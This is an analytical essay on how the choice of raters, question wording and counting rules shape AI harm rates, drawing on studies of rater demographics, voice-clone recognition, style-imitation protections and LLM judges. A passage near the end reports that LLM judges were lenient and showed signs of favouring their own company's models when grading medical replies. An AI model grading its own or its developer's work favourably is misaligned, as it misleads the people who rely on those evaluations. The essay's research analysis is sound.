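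The team also found that most of the improvement from using traits with familiar raters came from people whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description works as an ID number, and the model can learn her rating habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

*Whose View of Safety?* cites this work and still calls demographics "a crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. The two positions can be reconciled because the cited work is about predicting individuals' views, while the proxy claim is about comparing group averages. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. The reverse mistake is to conclude that groups have the same average view because predictions of individuals' views are poor.

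Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each judge one output from a model, and 35% of the women and 25% of the men mark theirs as harmful. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A developer that allows a harm rate of up to 30% would reject the model on the women's ratings but release it on the men's. Yet knowing a rater's gender wouldn't change the best guess about that person's answer. Most raters of either gender don't mark their output as harmful, so the best guess for everyone is "not harmful", which is right 70% of the time overall.

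The averages are stable because individual quirks mostly cancel out over a thousand people, which doesn't happen in a guess about one person.

Orlikowski and colleagues' results are a weak argument against reporting harm rates by group, because a harm rate is an average. They are a much stronger argument against the common shortcut of putting one woman or one Black rater on a panel of five and treating that person's answer as the group's view. The same objection applies to a dataset's labels when each comment has only one Black rater, even if the dataset has many Black raters overall.

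### What the gaps do to a reported rate

*Whose View of Safety?* includes a simulation that comes close to measuring how changing the raters affects a harm rate. Evaluators often collect only three to five ratings per output, so the researchers drew five ratings of each picture from one group and five from everyone else. They averaged each set and counted the picture as unsafe for that set if the average was above a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept only the pictures on which the two sets disagreed in the same direction at least half the time.

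Women flagged 9 to 14 more pictures than men in each of the sexually explicit, violent and biased categories, or about 3–4% of the 1,000 pictures in total. In the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 pictures that everyone else passed, or 5–6%. White raters passed 17 that the other raters flagged, or about 4%. The harm rate would change by less than these percentages if the group also disagreed with everyone else in the opposite direction on some pictures. It could change by more because the simulation leaves out pictures on which the verdict changed in fewer than half of the repetitions.

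The 0.57 for Black and white raters can also give a rough estimate of how far the harm rate moves. If people's sense of how harmful a picture is follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a 0.57 chance puts the average Black rater a quarter of a standard deviation above the average white rater. How much this changes the harm rate depends on how bad a picture has to be before it counts as harmful.

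| What counts as harmful | White raters | Black raters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most serious cases | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Moderate and serious cases | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Anything at all troubling | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The percentages for white raters are invented, and those for Black raters are calculated from them. Replacing an all-white panel with an all-Black one would raise the harm rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, while moving the threshold from the first row to the last would raise it by 45 points or more with the same raters. Few evaluators would replace a whole panel. If the rest of the panel is white, increasing the share of Black raters from 10% to 30% would add 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points at the middle threshold. That could still push a model with a 14% harm rate over a developer's 15% limit.

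The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of raters. In DIVE, men's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.24 when the question changed from harm to themselves to harm to others. That 0.39 increase is larger than the 0.23 gap between men and women on the first question. White raters' average for harm to others, 1.15, was almost as high as Black raters' average for harm to themselves. An evaluator who compared one study's "harmful to you" with another's "harmful to others" could mistake a difference in wording for a difference between populations, or miss a real difference.

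The harm rate depends on how answers are counted. In DICES, raters were unsure about 6% of the time, so counting "unsure" as unsafe would raise the rate from 33% to 39%, a bigger change than the 4-point gender gap in the example based on Ali and colleagues' odds ratio. The rule that one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe matters even more. With 16 questions, a rater who answered "yes" to each one 2.5% of the time would call 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or 33%, of conversations unsafe if the answers were independent. Real answers tend to cluster, but adding questions under this rule can still raise the harm rate and never lower it.

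The largest difference in DICES was between experts and the public. Aroyo and colleagues found that Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of the diverse panel on 34% of the 350 conversations. Of the 350, 30% were rated unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the panel, so the experts' harm rate was 26 percentage points higher. Expertise may not explain the whole gap, because requiring less than a majority of the panel to call a conversation unsafe would have narrowed it.

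Groups of raters can also disagree strongly about a few outputs without much effect on the overall harm rate. By majority vote, Black raters would have failed the conversation about the lynching tree and white raters would have passed it. In a test set of 350 conversations, changing that one verdict moves the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points.

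## Whether perception creates the harm or only reveals it

The Black raters and the white raters can both be right about the lynching tree conversation if the question is how many people the chatbot's reply upset, because each group reported its own reaction. But if the question is whether the reply makes light of lynching, some raters may be mistaken because they missed the reference.

An evaluator can tell whether a reaction is the harm or only evidence of it by asking whether anything would be wrong with the output if nobody reacted, and whether everyone who reacted could be mistaken. If the reaction is the harm, the raters have to be people who would have it in real life. If it is only evidence, the most accurate raters are best, such as the clinicians who spotted endorsements that lay raters missed.

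### What perception adds to each harm

Offence comes closest to being created by perception. A joke that nobody finds demeaning has offended nobody, and people who sincerely say a joke offended them are rarely wrong about that, even if they misread the joke.

Listeners are confused only if they believe something false. Suppose 40% of listeners think David Greene licensed his voice to Google. The confusion rate is 40% if he didn't and zero if he did, even though listeners would give the same answers in both cases. Their answers show what they believe, but only Greene's and Google's records can show whether it's true. An evaluator should therefore ask raters what they believe, rather than whether the output is misleading, and then check their answers against the facts.

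Impersonation is harder to classify. An impersonation rate measures how many people mistake an output for the real person, so it depends on perception. But imitating people can wrong them even when that rate is zero. Suppose an advertiser clones a singer's voice and announces that it is synthetic. Everyone recognises the singer's voice, but nobody is fooled. The advertiser has still used her voice without paying her or giving her the chance to refuse, and listeners can't tell from the recording whether she agreed.

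Even if nobody was fooled, the singer lost a fee and a choice, and she could complain about both without ever hearing the advertisement. That complaint is stronger than one about distress, though distress can also occur. In *VoiceMorph* (2025), people who listened to altered and cloned versions of their own voices all reported discomfort. But distress alone would just be offence felt by one person. *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers, also notes that the brain's special treatment of one's own voice doesn't by itself show that cloning threatens identity.

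Her complaint still depends on somebody's perception, because the advertiser gains little from using her voice if no listener can tell whose it is. Whether listeners recognise the voice as hers and whether they believe she is really speaking are therefore separate things to measure.

| Harm | What raters can report | What the evaluator must check elsewhere | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Their own reaction | Whether they misread the output | People who will meet the output or whom it is about |
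| Confusion | What they believe | Whether the belief is false | People who might act on the belief |
| Impersonation | Whether they think the real person is speaking | Who or what made the recording | People who will meet the output |
| Imitation without consent | Whether they recognise the person | Whether the person agreed | People who know the voice or face |

### A labelled parody and an unfamiliar slur

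Suppose a comedian clones Greene's voice for a sketch and labels it as an AI parody. Of the people who hear it, 90% say it sounds like Greene and 3% think it is Greene. The 90% shouldn't count as harm, because a parody has to be recognisable to work. The 3% is the impersonation rate, but only for the labelled clip. If people are likely to share the clip without the label, a separate group of raters should hear it unlabelled. Greene may dislike the sketch, and he is the authority on that. But whether it wrongs him depends on how much freedom people should have to mock public figures, and neither his reaction nor the audience's can settle that question.

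Readers may not recognize a slur. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a funny team name and it suggests an old insult for an ethnic group. None of the readers has seen the word before, so none is offended. An evaluator measuring how many readers the output offended would be correct to report 0%. But the word is a slur because of how people have used it, even if these readers don't know that. The team may print it on their shirts and wear them in front of people who recognize it.

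An evaluator checking whether an output contains a slur needs raters who know the word, probably members of the group it insults or people who study such language. Reactions from raters who don't know the word are still useful because they show that users are unlikely to catch the problem themselves. Averaging the two sets of ratings would be a mistake, since the first identifies what the word means and the second measures offence among readers.

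### What listeners hear in a clone

Voice cloning is a good way to test the distinction, because researchers know who made each recording and can compare that with what people hear. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played people pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The speakers were 100 public figures with American accents, recorded in interviews and podcasts. Cartesia's commercial system, Sonic 3, produced the clones. The 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgments, about two-thirds of them on blends of two people's voices.

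Listeners judged a voice clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be the same person 59% of the time. When the clone was of a different speaker of the same gender and a similar age and accent, they gave that answer 27% of the time. These mismatched pairs are a reasonable control, so the net rate is 59 − 27 = 32 percentage points.

This result doesn't show that the clones were poor, because listeners also struggled to match real recordings. They matched two real recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time and wrongly matched real recordings of different speakers 26% of the time, a net rate of 43 points. By this measure, a clone conveyed about three-quarters as much of the speaker's identity as a second real recording did. The clones' net rate rises to 48 points if a pair counts as a match only when most of its listeners said "same", with rates of 58% for clones of the speaker and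 10.5% for clones of someone else.

The total of 124,876 judgments also makes the results look more certain than they are, because ten listeners supplied 30% of those judgments and one person judged 5,509 pairs.

Speaker-recognition software judged the clones very differently from human listeners. When Tang and Groh counted it as correct to accept a clone as its source, the four best models had error rates of only 3–5% on pairs that included a clone. Human listeners rejected 41% of the same-speaker clones. If a bank uses such software to identify callers, a thief with a clone can get into an account even if the clone wouldn't convince a person. This harm doesn't depend on human perception, and a panel of listeners would underestimate the danger.

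*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of speaker identification, concludes that the evidence doesn't support the idea that everyone has a stable, unique voiceprint. People sound different depending on their mood, their health and the microphone. So software isn't necessarily detecting a voice's true identity while people only approximate it. Who made a recording is a matter of fact, but whether a synthetic voice counts as "Greene's voice" depends partly on who has to recognise it and what they will do as a result.

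### Why another study found 80%

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people matched a clone to its source about 80% of the time. Their figures in the table are medians across listeners, while VIPBench's are averages across pairs, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | "Same person", Tang and Groh | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues |
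|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% | not tested |
| Another real recording of the speaker | 69% | 100% |
| A clone of the speaker | 59% | 83% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% | 11% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% | 4% |

The source of the recordings probably matters more than the quality of the clones, which can't be the main explanation because the studies differ even more on real recordings of the same speaker than on clones. Barrington and colleagues used clips that 220 ordinary Americans had recorded of themselves answering prompts on a website. Each person probably used the same microphone and room for all their clips, and the researchers built the clone from two of them. Tang and Groh compared separate interviews, and they made each clone from a different recording than the one listeners heard beside it. When they played two parts of a single recording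 instead, matches rose to 91%.

Another difference is that Barrington and colleagues removed listeners who failed an attention check, while Tang and Groh removed nobody. Careless answers pull every match rate towards 50%, which would lower the rate for clones and raise it for controls, as in VIPBench.

The cloning systems may also have contributed, since Barrington and colleagues used one from ElevenLabs. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), people's accuracy at spotting fake speech ranged from about 61% for the most convincing types of system to 77% for the least. But nobody has compared the two cloning systems using the same identity test and the same speakers, so how much they contributed is unknown.

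The right figure depends on the situation. Someone comparing a suspicious voicemail with an older one from the same phone is in a similar position to Barrington's listeners. Someone who wonders whether an AI podcast host is the man they used to hear on the radio has to match a voice across different recordings, so VIPBench is more relevant.

A listener can recognize whose voice a clip imitates and still hear that it is synthetic, so neither study's identity rate is the share of people a clone would fool. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and these listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones. The identity rate is the one that matters for the singer in the advertisement, while a bank worried that clones will trick its staff needs to know both rates.

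### People who know the voice

Most of VIPBench's listeners were effectively strangers to the speakers. In each trial, Tang and Groh asked who the first speaker was and offered four names and "I don't know". Listeners failed to pick the right name in 78% of the judgments. The paper doesn't separately report how often listeners answered "same" when they picked the right name and when they didn't, so it's unclear whether those who picked it were harder to fool.

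The paper's appendix compares the two groups only on how well software predicted their answers. The best model's scores correlated at 0.63 with the answers of listeners who didn't name the speaker and at 0.56 with the answers of those who did. The second figure covers fewer than half the pairs, and some of those had only three judgments from listeners who knew the speaker, so the difference doesn't show that familiar listeners hear differently.

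The measure of familiarity is also weak. Listeners picked the right name 22% of the time, less than the 25% expected from choosing among four names at random, so some of the "familiar" listeners were probably guessing. Tang and Groh have released every judgment with a familiarity label, so other researchers could calculate the missing rates but would have to account for the guessing.

Studies of real voices show that people recognise a speaker much more accurately when they know that person well. For *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) recruited couples and played them sounds of about half a second, such as "um". People recognised their partner 91% of the time, compared with 64% for a voice they had learned in a short training session. When the researchers altered the pitch and resonance of recorded sentences,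 each step made people less likely to identify their partner but had little effect on how well they identified the newly learned voice. This is partly because accuracy for the partner started higher and had further to fall, but the result still suggests that people have a precise idea of how their partner sounds and reject a voice that doesn't fit it.

The gap was smaller in a later experiment with ordinary speech because the task was easier. In *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025), people identified a friend's or partner's voice 98.9% of the time and a voice they had been trained to recognize 87.6% of the time.

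If close relations notice small departures, they should also be good at detecting clones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, suggest that a clone that fools strangers may not convince people who know the speaker well, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*. They cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then collected ratings from 47 of these people and 47 strangers. Those who knew the speaker rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings, or at best equal. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. A developer who tested a voice product only on strangers could conclude that cloning had improved the voice.

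Looser acquaintance seems to offer much less protection. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Barnekow and colleagues in which people spotted only 37% of the voice clones of a professor they knew. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 28 Spanish listeners tried to tell real celebrity interviews from clones. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, which was not a significant difference.

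These results may fit together if familiarity is a matter of degree. A student who hears a professor in one room, speaking in one style, may have too narrow an idea of the voice to notice what a clone gets wrong. A partner has heard the same voice laughing, shouting and half asleep. But none of these experiments asked partners or relatives to tell a real recording from a clone, so it is plausible but not established that a good clone wouldn't fool the family. Listeners can also recognise the person in a clone while knowing it is an imitation. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026), followers of two online content creators often noticed the likeness in a clone while pointing out where it differed from the original.

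Suppose a clone of a woman's voice fools 60% of strangers and 10% of her family. Her family are the better judges of whether it sounds like her, but the right harm rate depends on whom fraudsters call. If they call her employer's new payroll clerk, the clerk's mistake costs her money, so the strangers' rate is the relevant one. If they call her mother and ask for bail, the family's rate is. A fraud ring that made 90% of its calls to relatives and 10% to companies would, at these rates, fool 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of the people it reached.

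The 60% figure for strangers also needs a control. A clerk who has never heard the woman speak might believe any caller who gave her name and sounded roughly the right age and sex. If a different synthetic voice fooled 58% of clerks, the likeness added only 2 points, and most of the danger came from the clerks' willingness to trust a caller. Their false belief would be just as harmful, but restricting voice cloning would do little to prevent it in that case. The likeness probably matters most with colleagues, customers and fans, who know how someone sounds but may not know the voice well enough to catch the errors.

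### Recognisable to whom?

Courts have to decide whose recognition counts when someone complains about an imitation. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the singer Bette Midler had declined to perform in a Ford car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. A federal appeals court held that an advertiser takes something that isn't its own when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The rule doesn't require anyone to believe that Midler was singing, but it requires the voice to be widely known, so the relevant listeners are the broad public that knows it.

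Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices whether or not they are famous. It covers a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, uses a similar test and would create a national right against unauthorised digital replicas. Labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-generated would not be a defence under the bill, although it has separate exceptions for uses such as parody. This fits the view that imitation can wrong someone even when nobody is deceived.

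Neither text specifies who must find the voice identifiable. This hardly matters for Midler, whose voice millions of people could identify, but it decides a schoolteacher's case. Almost everyone at her school might recognise her voice, while almost nobody in a random sample of Tennesseans would.

Under defamation law, which protects people's reputations from false statements, a statement can clearly defame someone it doesn't name, provided that people who received it reasonably understood it to be about that person. In the English case *Morgan v Odhams Press* (1971), a newspaper reported that a dog-doping gang had kidnapped a young woman, without naming Johnny Morgan. Six witnesses who had seen him with her thought the article was about him. The House of Lords held that this was enough for a jury to consider, even though most of the paper's readers had never heard of him.

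This is a sensible rule for reputation, because acquaintances are the people whose opinions can lead to someone losing a job or a friend. Yang and colleagues mention a Maryland school principal harmed by a fake recording. The reactions of staff and parents to such a recording matter far more than those of the general public. Suppose 10,000 people hear a similar clip, 40 of them know the speaker, and 30 of those recognise the voice. The recognition rate is 0.3% among everyone who heard the clip and 75% among those who know the speaker. An evaluator who reported only the 0.3% would miss nearly all the damage to the speaker.

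One weakness of asking acquaintances is that they may hear a likeness because somebody suggested it. The friends who wrote to Greene volunteered their impressions, and friends who heard no resemblance had no reason to write. A fairer test would play acquaintances several synthetic voices without naming anyone and ask whether they recognise any of them. If 75% name Greene for the disputed voice and 5% name him for the others, the net recognition rate is 70 percentage points.

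Private people may not have enough acquaintances willing to take part, so listeners who know the accent could be a partial substitute. In *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) asked people to sort clips from the Northern Irish television comedy *Derry Girls* by speaker. Knowing the programme helped most, but familiarity with Northern Irish accents also improved accuracy. Listeners who know the accent would be better than a random panel at comparing a clone with a real recording, but they couldn't show whether the speaker's colleagues would recognise the clone unprompted.

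### Who can judge an artist's style

Illustrators have a related complaint that image generators imitate their style. A style is harder to attribute than a voice because several artists can share one. Two studies from the earlier years of image generators chose different judges.

Shawn Shan and colleagues (2023) developed Glaze, a tool that makes small changes to an artist's pictures before they go online. People barely notice the changes, but a model trained on the altered pictures is supposed to learn the wrong style. The team tested Glaze by showing the resulting imitations to artists. The artists judged that Glaze disrupted the imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to get around it.

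Robert Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, concluded by contrast that imitators could easily bypass all the existing protections. They cleaned protected pictures with simple methods, such as upscaling, and then trained models on them. Crowd workers compared these models' imitations with imitations made from unprotected pictures. With the best cleaning method, the workers often chose the two at similar rates.

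This disagreement shouldn't be attributed to the judges, because the studies differed in other ways. Hönig's team used different methods to defeat the protection, and one panel judged which of two imitations was better while the other judged whether a single imitation succeeded. A cleaner comparison would show both panels the same pictures and ask them the same question.

Who should judge AI imitations of an artist's work depends on her complaint. If she says cheap imitations are taking her commissions, the raters should be potential clients. Trained artists may notice clumsy brushwork that a client commissioning a book cover would never see, so an imitation they consider a failure could still take work from her. Crowd workers are a rough stand-in for clients, since few of them buy illustrations. If she fears that people will think she made the imitations, her followers are the right raters,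 because they know her work and might believe it. But if she objects that somebody trained a model on her pictures without asking, the training records can show whether that happened. Her complaint would stand even if the model had learned nothing recognisable from the pictures.

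## Whether one group, or a model, can report another's perception

Crowd workers can stand in for an illustrator's clients only if they judge the imitations roughly as clients would. The same condition applies whenever an evaluator can't reach the population that matters. If raters could accurately report how other people would react, almost any convenient sample would do. Forty people from a crowdwork site could then represent Brazilian viewers or Native Americans, and a language model that could do the same would be even cheaper.

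A vicarious rating is a rater's estimate of how other people would react. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that an evaluator can recruit fewer members of a group if another group can accurately represent their opinions, but has to recruit from every group if none can represent another.

### Three questions that look alike

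Evaluators often treat the following questions as interchangeable, but different evidence would show that an answer is wrong.

| Question | What the answer is | What could show it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this harmful to you? | A report of the rater's own reaction | Very little, if the rater is sincere |
| Would other people find it harmful? | A prediction | Those people's own ratings |
| Does it break the rule? | An application of a written policy | The text of the policy |

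A rater can judge the same picture differently for themselves, for other viewers and under a content policy. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that the 637 raters of the DIVE images left beside their scores. One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". A rater who has read the prompt may not mind the picture, but one commented, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains." The picture also breaks no rule if the policy bans blood and doesn't mention paint. Combining these answers into one harm score would hide that the problem arises only when somebody sees the picture without its prompt.

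### Who "any other people" are

Raters scored how harmful "any other people" would find each image, but the form didn't specify which people. About 79% of raters gave a higher average score for others than for themselves, and 11% gave a lower one.

The word "any" may explain part of this. If a rater thinks that 95 people out of 100 would score a picture 0 and the other five would score it 4, the average score would be 0.2, but the rater could reasonably answer 4 to "would any other people find this harmful?" The prompt may explain some of the rest, since raters had read it and knew that other viewers might not have. Wang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

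Different groups may also have imagined different people. The gap between the two scores was smaller for women and Black raters than for men and white raters. When the researchers left out 350 sexual or gender-related pictures, the difference between the women's gap and the men's barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.14 points, so it probably wasn't mainly due to women reacting to pictures of women. It is still unclear whether the groups had different "others" in mind or disagreed about how sensitive the same people are.

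When raters judged an image whose prompt involved the n-word, every non-Black rater called it unsafe and every Black rater called it safe. Using the non-Black raters' judgments to estimate the Black raters' would have given the wrong answer for every Black rater.

Raters agreed more about harm to others (0.66) than about harm to themselves (0.57) on the paper's measure of agreement, although its text reports the opposite. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily make vicarious ratings more reliable, because raters may just share an idea of what the public dislikes. The study didn't compare that idea with any particular public's reactions.

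Raters also judged things they hadn't been asked about. Some scored the prompt as well as the picture ("The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is"), and some took a badly drawn face as a sign that the person shown was in pain. Wang and colleagues recommend separate questions about harm to oneself, harm to others and image quality. Evaluators should also specify who the "others" are. They can check answers to "How harmful would most Black Americans find this?" against Black Americans' own ratings, but they couldn't check an answer about "any other people" against any sample.

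### Predicting the other party

An earlier experiment asked people to predict how specific groups would react, then checked their predictions. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 Americans, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, rated how offensive they found each comment, then how offensive members of the other two groups would find it.

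The researchers took each group's majority answer and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares two ways of estimating a group's reactions, one using the other group's predictions and one using the other group's own reactions.

| Whose reactions | Estimated by | General comments: prediction | General comments: own reaction | Abortion: prediction | Abortion: own reaction |
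|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

On general comments, asking people to imagine the other group's reactions was about as accurate as asking for their own. On abortion, it was less accurate in all six cases. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats on this topic (0.57), but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats said. An evaluator who saw only the predictions would have mistaken that agreement for accuracy.

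Perfect prediction was impossible because the majority view of about six people is unreliable. Pandita and colleagues reanalysed the data and found an agreement of 0.18 between individual Democrats. By a standard formula, the average scores of two separate panels of six Democrats would then correlate at only about 0.57. For comments about guns, all the predictions were close to chance, but so was the agreement between the groups' own reactions, which suggests those ratings contained little that anyone could predict.

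The reanalysis found that Independents were the best stand-ins. An Independent's prediction for Democrats agreed with a Democrat's rating at 0.18, as well as two Democrats agreed with each other. For Republicans, an Independent's prediction agreed with a Republican's rating at 0.16, compared with 0.14 between two Republicans. These results reflect low agreement within each party as much as Independents' understanding of it. Pandita and colleagues suggest that an evaluator on a small budget might recruit extra Independents, but warn against this where comments may contain dog whistles, insults that most people outside the targeted group don't notice.

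### Whose labels models match

An LLM judge belongs to no population, so an evaluator has to find out whose verdicts its own resemble. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual human raters. The texts came from four datasets, two on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. Each model labelled each text with three prompts.

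The models showed no general preference for white raters, men or graduates. They agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters in the toxicity dataset that recorded race. The estimated probabilities of agreement for different groups were all between 0.46 and 0.55. How much raters disagreed with each other about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups isn't a substantial concern when models label data.

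That conclusion is too reassuring for harm rates, partly because the study used only two racial categories, white and non-white. In the same offensiveness dataset, Pei and Jurgens had found that Black raters gave higher scores than white raters and Hispanic raters gave lower ones. Combining Black and Hispanic raters could therefore hide a bias against either group.

Equal agreement with two groups also doesn't mean that a model gets either group's harm rate right. Suppose one group objects to 10 of 100 outputs, and another objects to the same 10 and 20 more. A model that flags the shared 10 and half of the other 20 agrees with each group on 90 outputs. But it flags 20% of the outputs as harmful, while the groups' rates are 10% and 30%.

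### Twenty-three models and a British panel

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows how averaging can hide errors for different groups. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers looked for other traits that appeared unusually often with it. For instance, twelve of the models tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance.

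The researchers found 1,580 such associations. They asked 247 people in the UK and the 23 models whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62, and the models' ratings were only about 0.11 points lower on average.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. Models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as 0.12 points more harmful. The pattern was similar across models from American, European and Chinese developers, so using several companies' models as judges wouldn't remove it.

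These gaps in average ratings are small on a five-point scale, but a harm rate depends on how many ratings cross a threshold. The models gave the top score about a third as often as people did, so an evaluator who used their ratings and counted only 5s as harmful would report about a third of the human rate.

The British panel isn't a universal standard either. About 90% of its members were white, and Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed stereotypes familiar only in other countries. They chose raters from a single country because they thought a global panel would disagree more. This makes the comparison clearer, but it shows only how closely the models match people in Britain. A model that differs from them on immigration might be closer to people in another country, or it might not match any group.

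### Four judges and two clinicians

When it takes expertise to recognize a harm, a model's judgments should match those of experts. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe chatbot should notice that something is missing and ask about it or qualify its answer. Four models answered, and the same four judged all the answers. Two independent clinicians then judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written each one or what the LLM judges had decided.

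| Judge | Share of the 50 replies judged overconfident |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% |
| More lenient clinician | 30% |
| Stricter clinician | 48% |

All four LLM judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of just 0.47, so part of the models' apparent error depends on which clinician the evaluator treats as correct.

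Adding more LLM judges might not solve this, because they can make the same mistakes. All four judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the more lenient one rejected five. A model can also be a poor judge of itself. GPT-5.5 called 14% of its 50 replies overconfident, while the other three judges called 30% of them overconfident on average. Some of that difference arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, though Afrasyab found signs that judges also favoured their own company's model.

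The sample was small, and the automatic deletions often produced strange messages. Of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies, 24 broke off mid-word and seven involved administrative or rewriting tasks. But in the 28 cases that Afrasyab considered real clinical questions with important information missing, the gap between the LLM judges and the human consensus was wider than in the full sample.

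### Telling a model whom to imitate

In persona prompting, the evaluator tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as "a 68-year-old Republican woman from Ohio". Repeating this with many personas could in principle produce a rate for any population, including people who are hard to recruit.

The most encouraging results come from opinion research. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. The simulated answers correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94. Hu and Collier, cited by Brown and colleagues, found that personas improved a model's predictions of human labels but accounted for less than 10% of the variation. That small share isn't surprising, since traits explained little of the variance in people's own ratings in PluriHarms.

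A model may still estimate a group's average well despite a weak effect on individual answers, but only if it has learned the group's real average. Gupta and colleagues found that models given a persona relied on stereotypes. If a model simulates a Republican this way, its answers reflect what other people think Republicans are like, and the evaluator repeats the errors of vicarious rating. In an early test, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to act as a registered member of one party and predict what would offend members of another. Its answers agreed more with a set of automatic offensive-language filters than with people.

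Simulated groups can also be too uniform. Bisbee and colleagues found that political opinions from personas varied much less than those of the real population. Too little variation can badly distort a harm rate. Suppose 30% of a group would object to an output, and the model gives the most likely answer for each of 1,000 simulated members. If the members' traits barely predict who objects, the most likely answer is always "not harmful", and the simulated rate is 0%. If 60% would object, the simulated rate is 100%. Asking the model what share of the group would object avoids this error, though the estimate could still be wrong.

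*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes a different remedy, from market research. Models asked directly for numerical ratings tend to give answers that are too similar or skewed, so its method lets the model reply in ordinary words, then matches the reply to the closest points on a rating scale. According to Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study*, the researchers compared simulated and real answers in 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The match reached 90% of the consistency that people would show if they took the same survey twice, and the spread of answers was realistic. Because the surveys asked about buying products and not about offense, they are good evidence that a model can predict whether people would buy a new shampoo, but much weaker evidence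 that it can predict whether they would find a joke demeaning.

### Simulated consumers in trademark disputes

Simulated respondents are an obvious option for confusion surveys, because finding the right consumers is expensive. Litigation consultants have started to recommend using simulated respondents, but only for preparation. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest using them to find leading questions, test alternative designs and decide whether a human survey is worth paying for. They say simulated answers should inform the real survey "rather than serving as evidence". They don't know whether models reproduce or amplify people's tendency to give answers that make them look good, and plan to study this.

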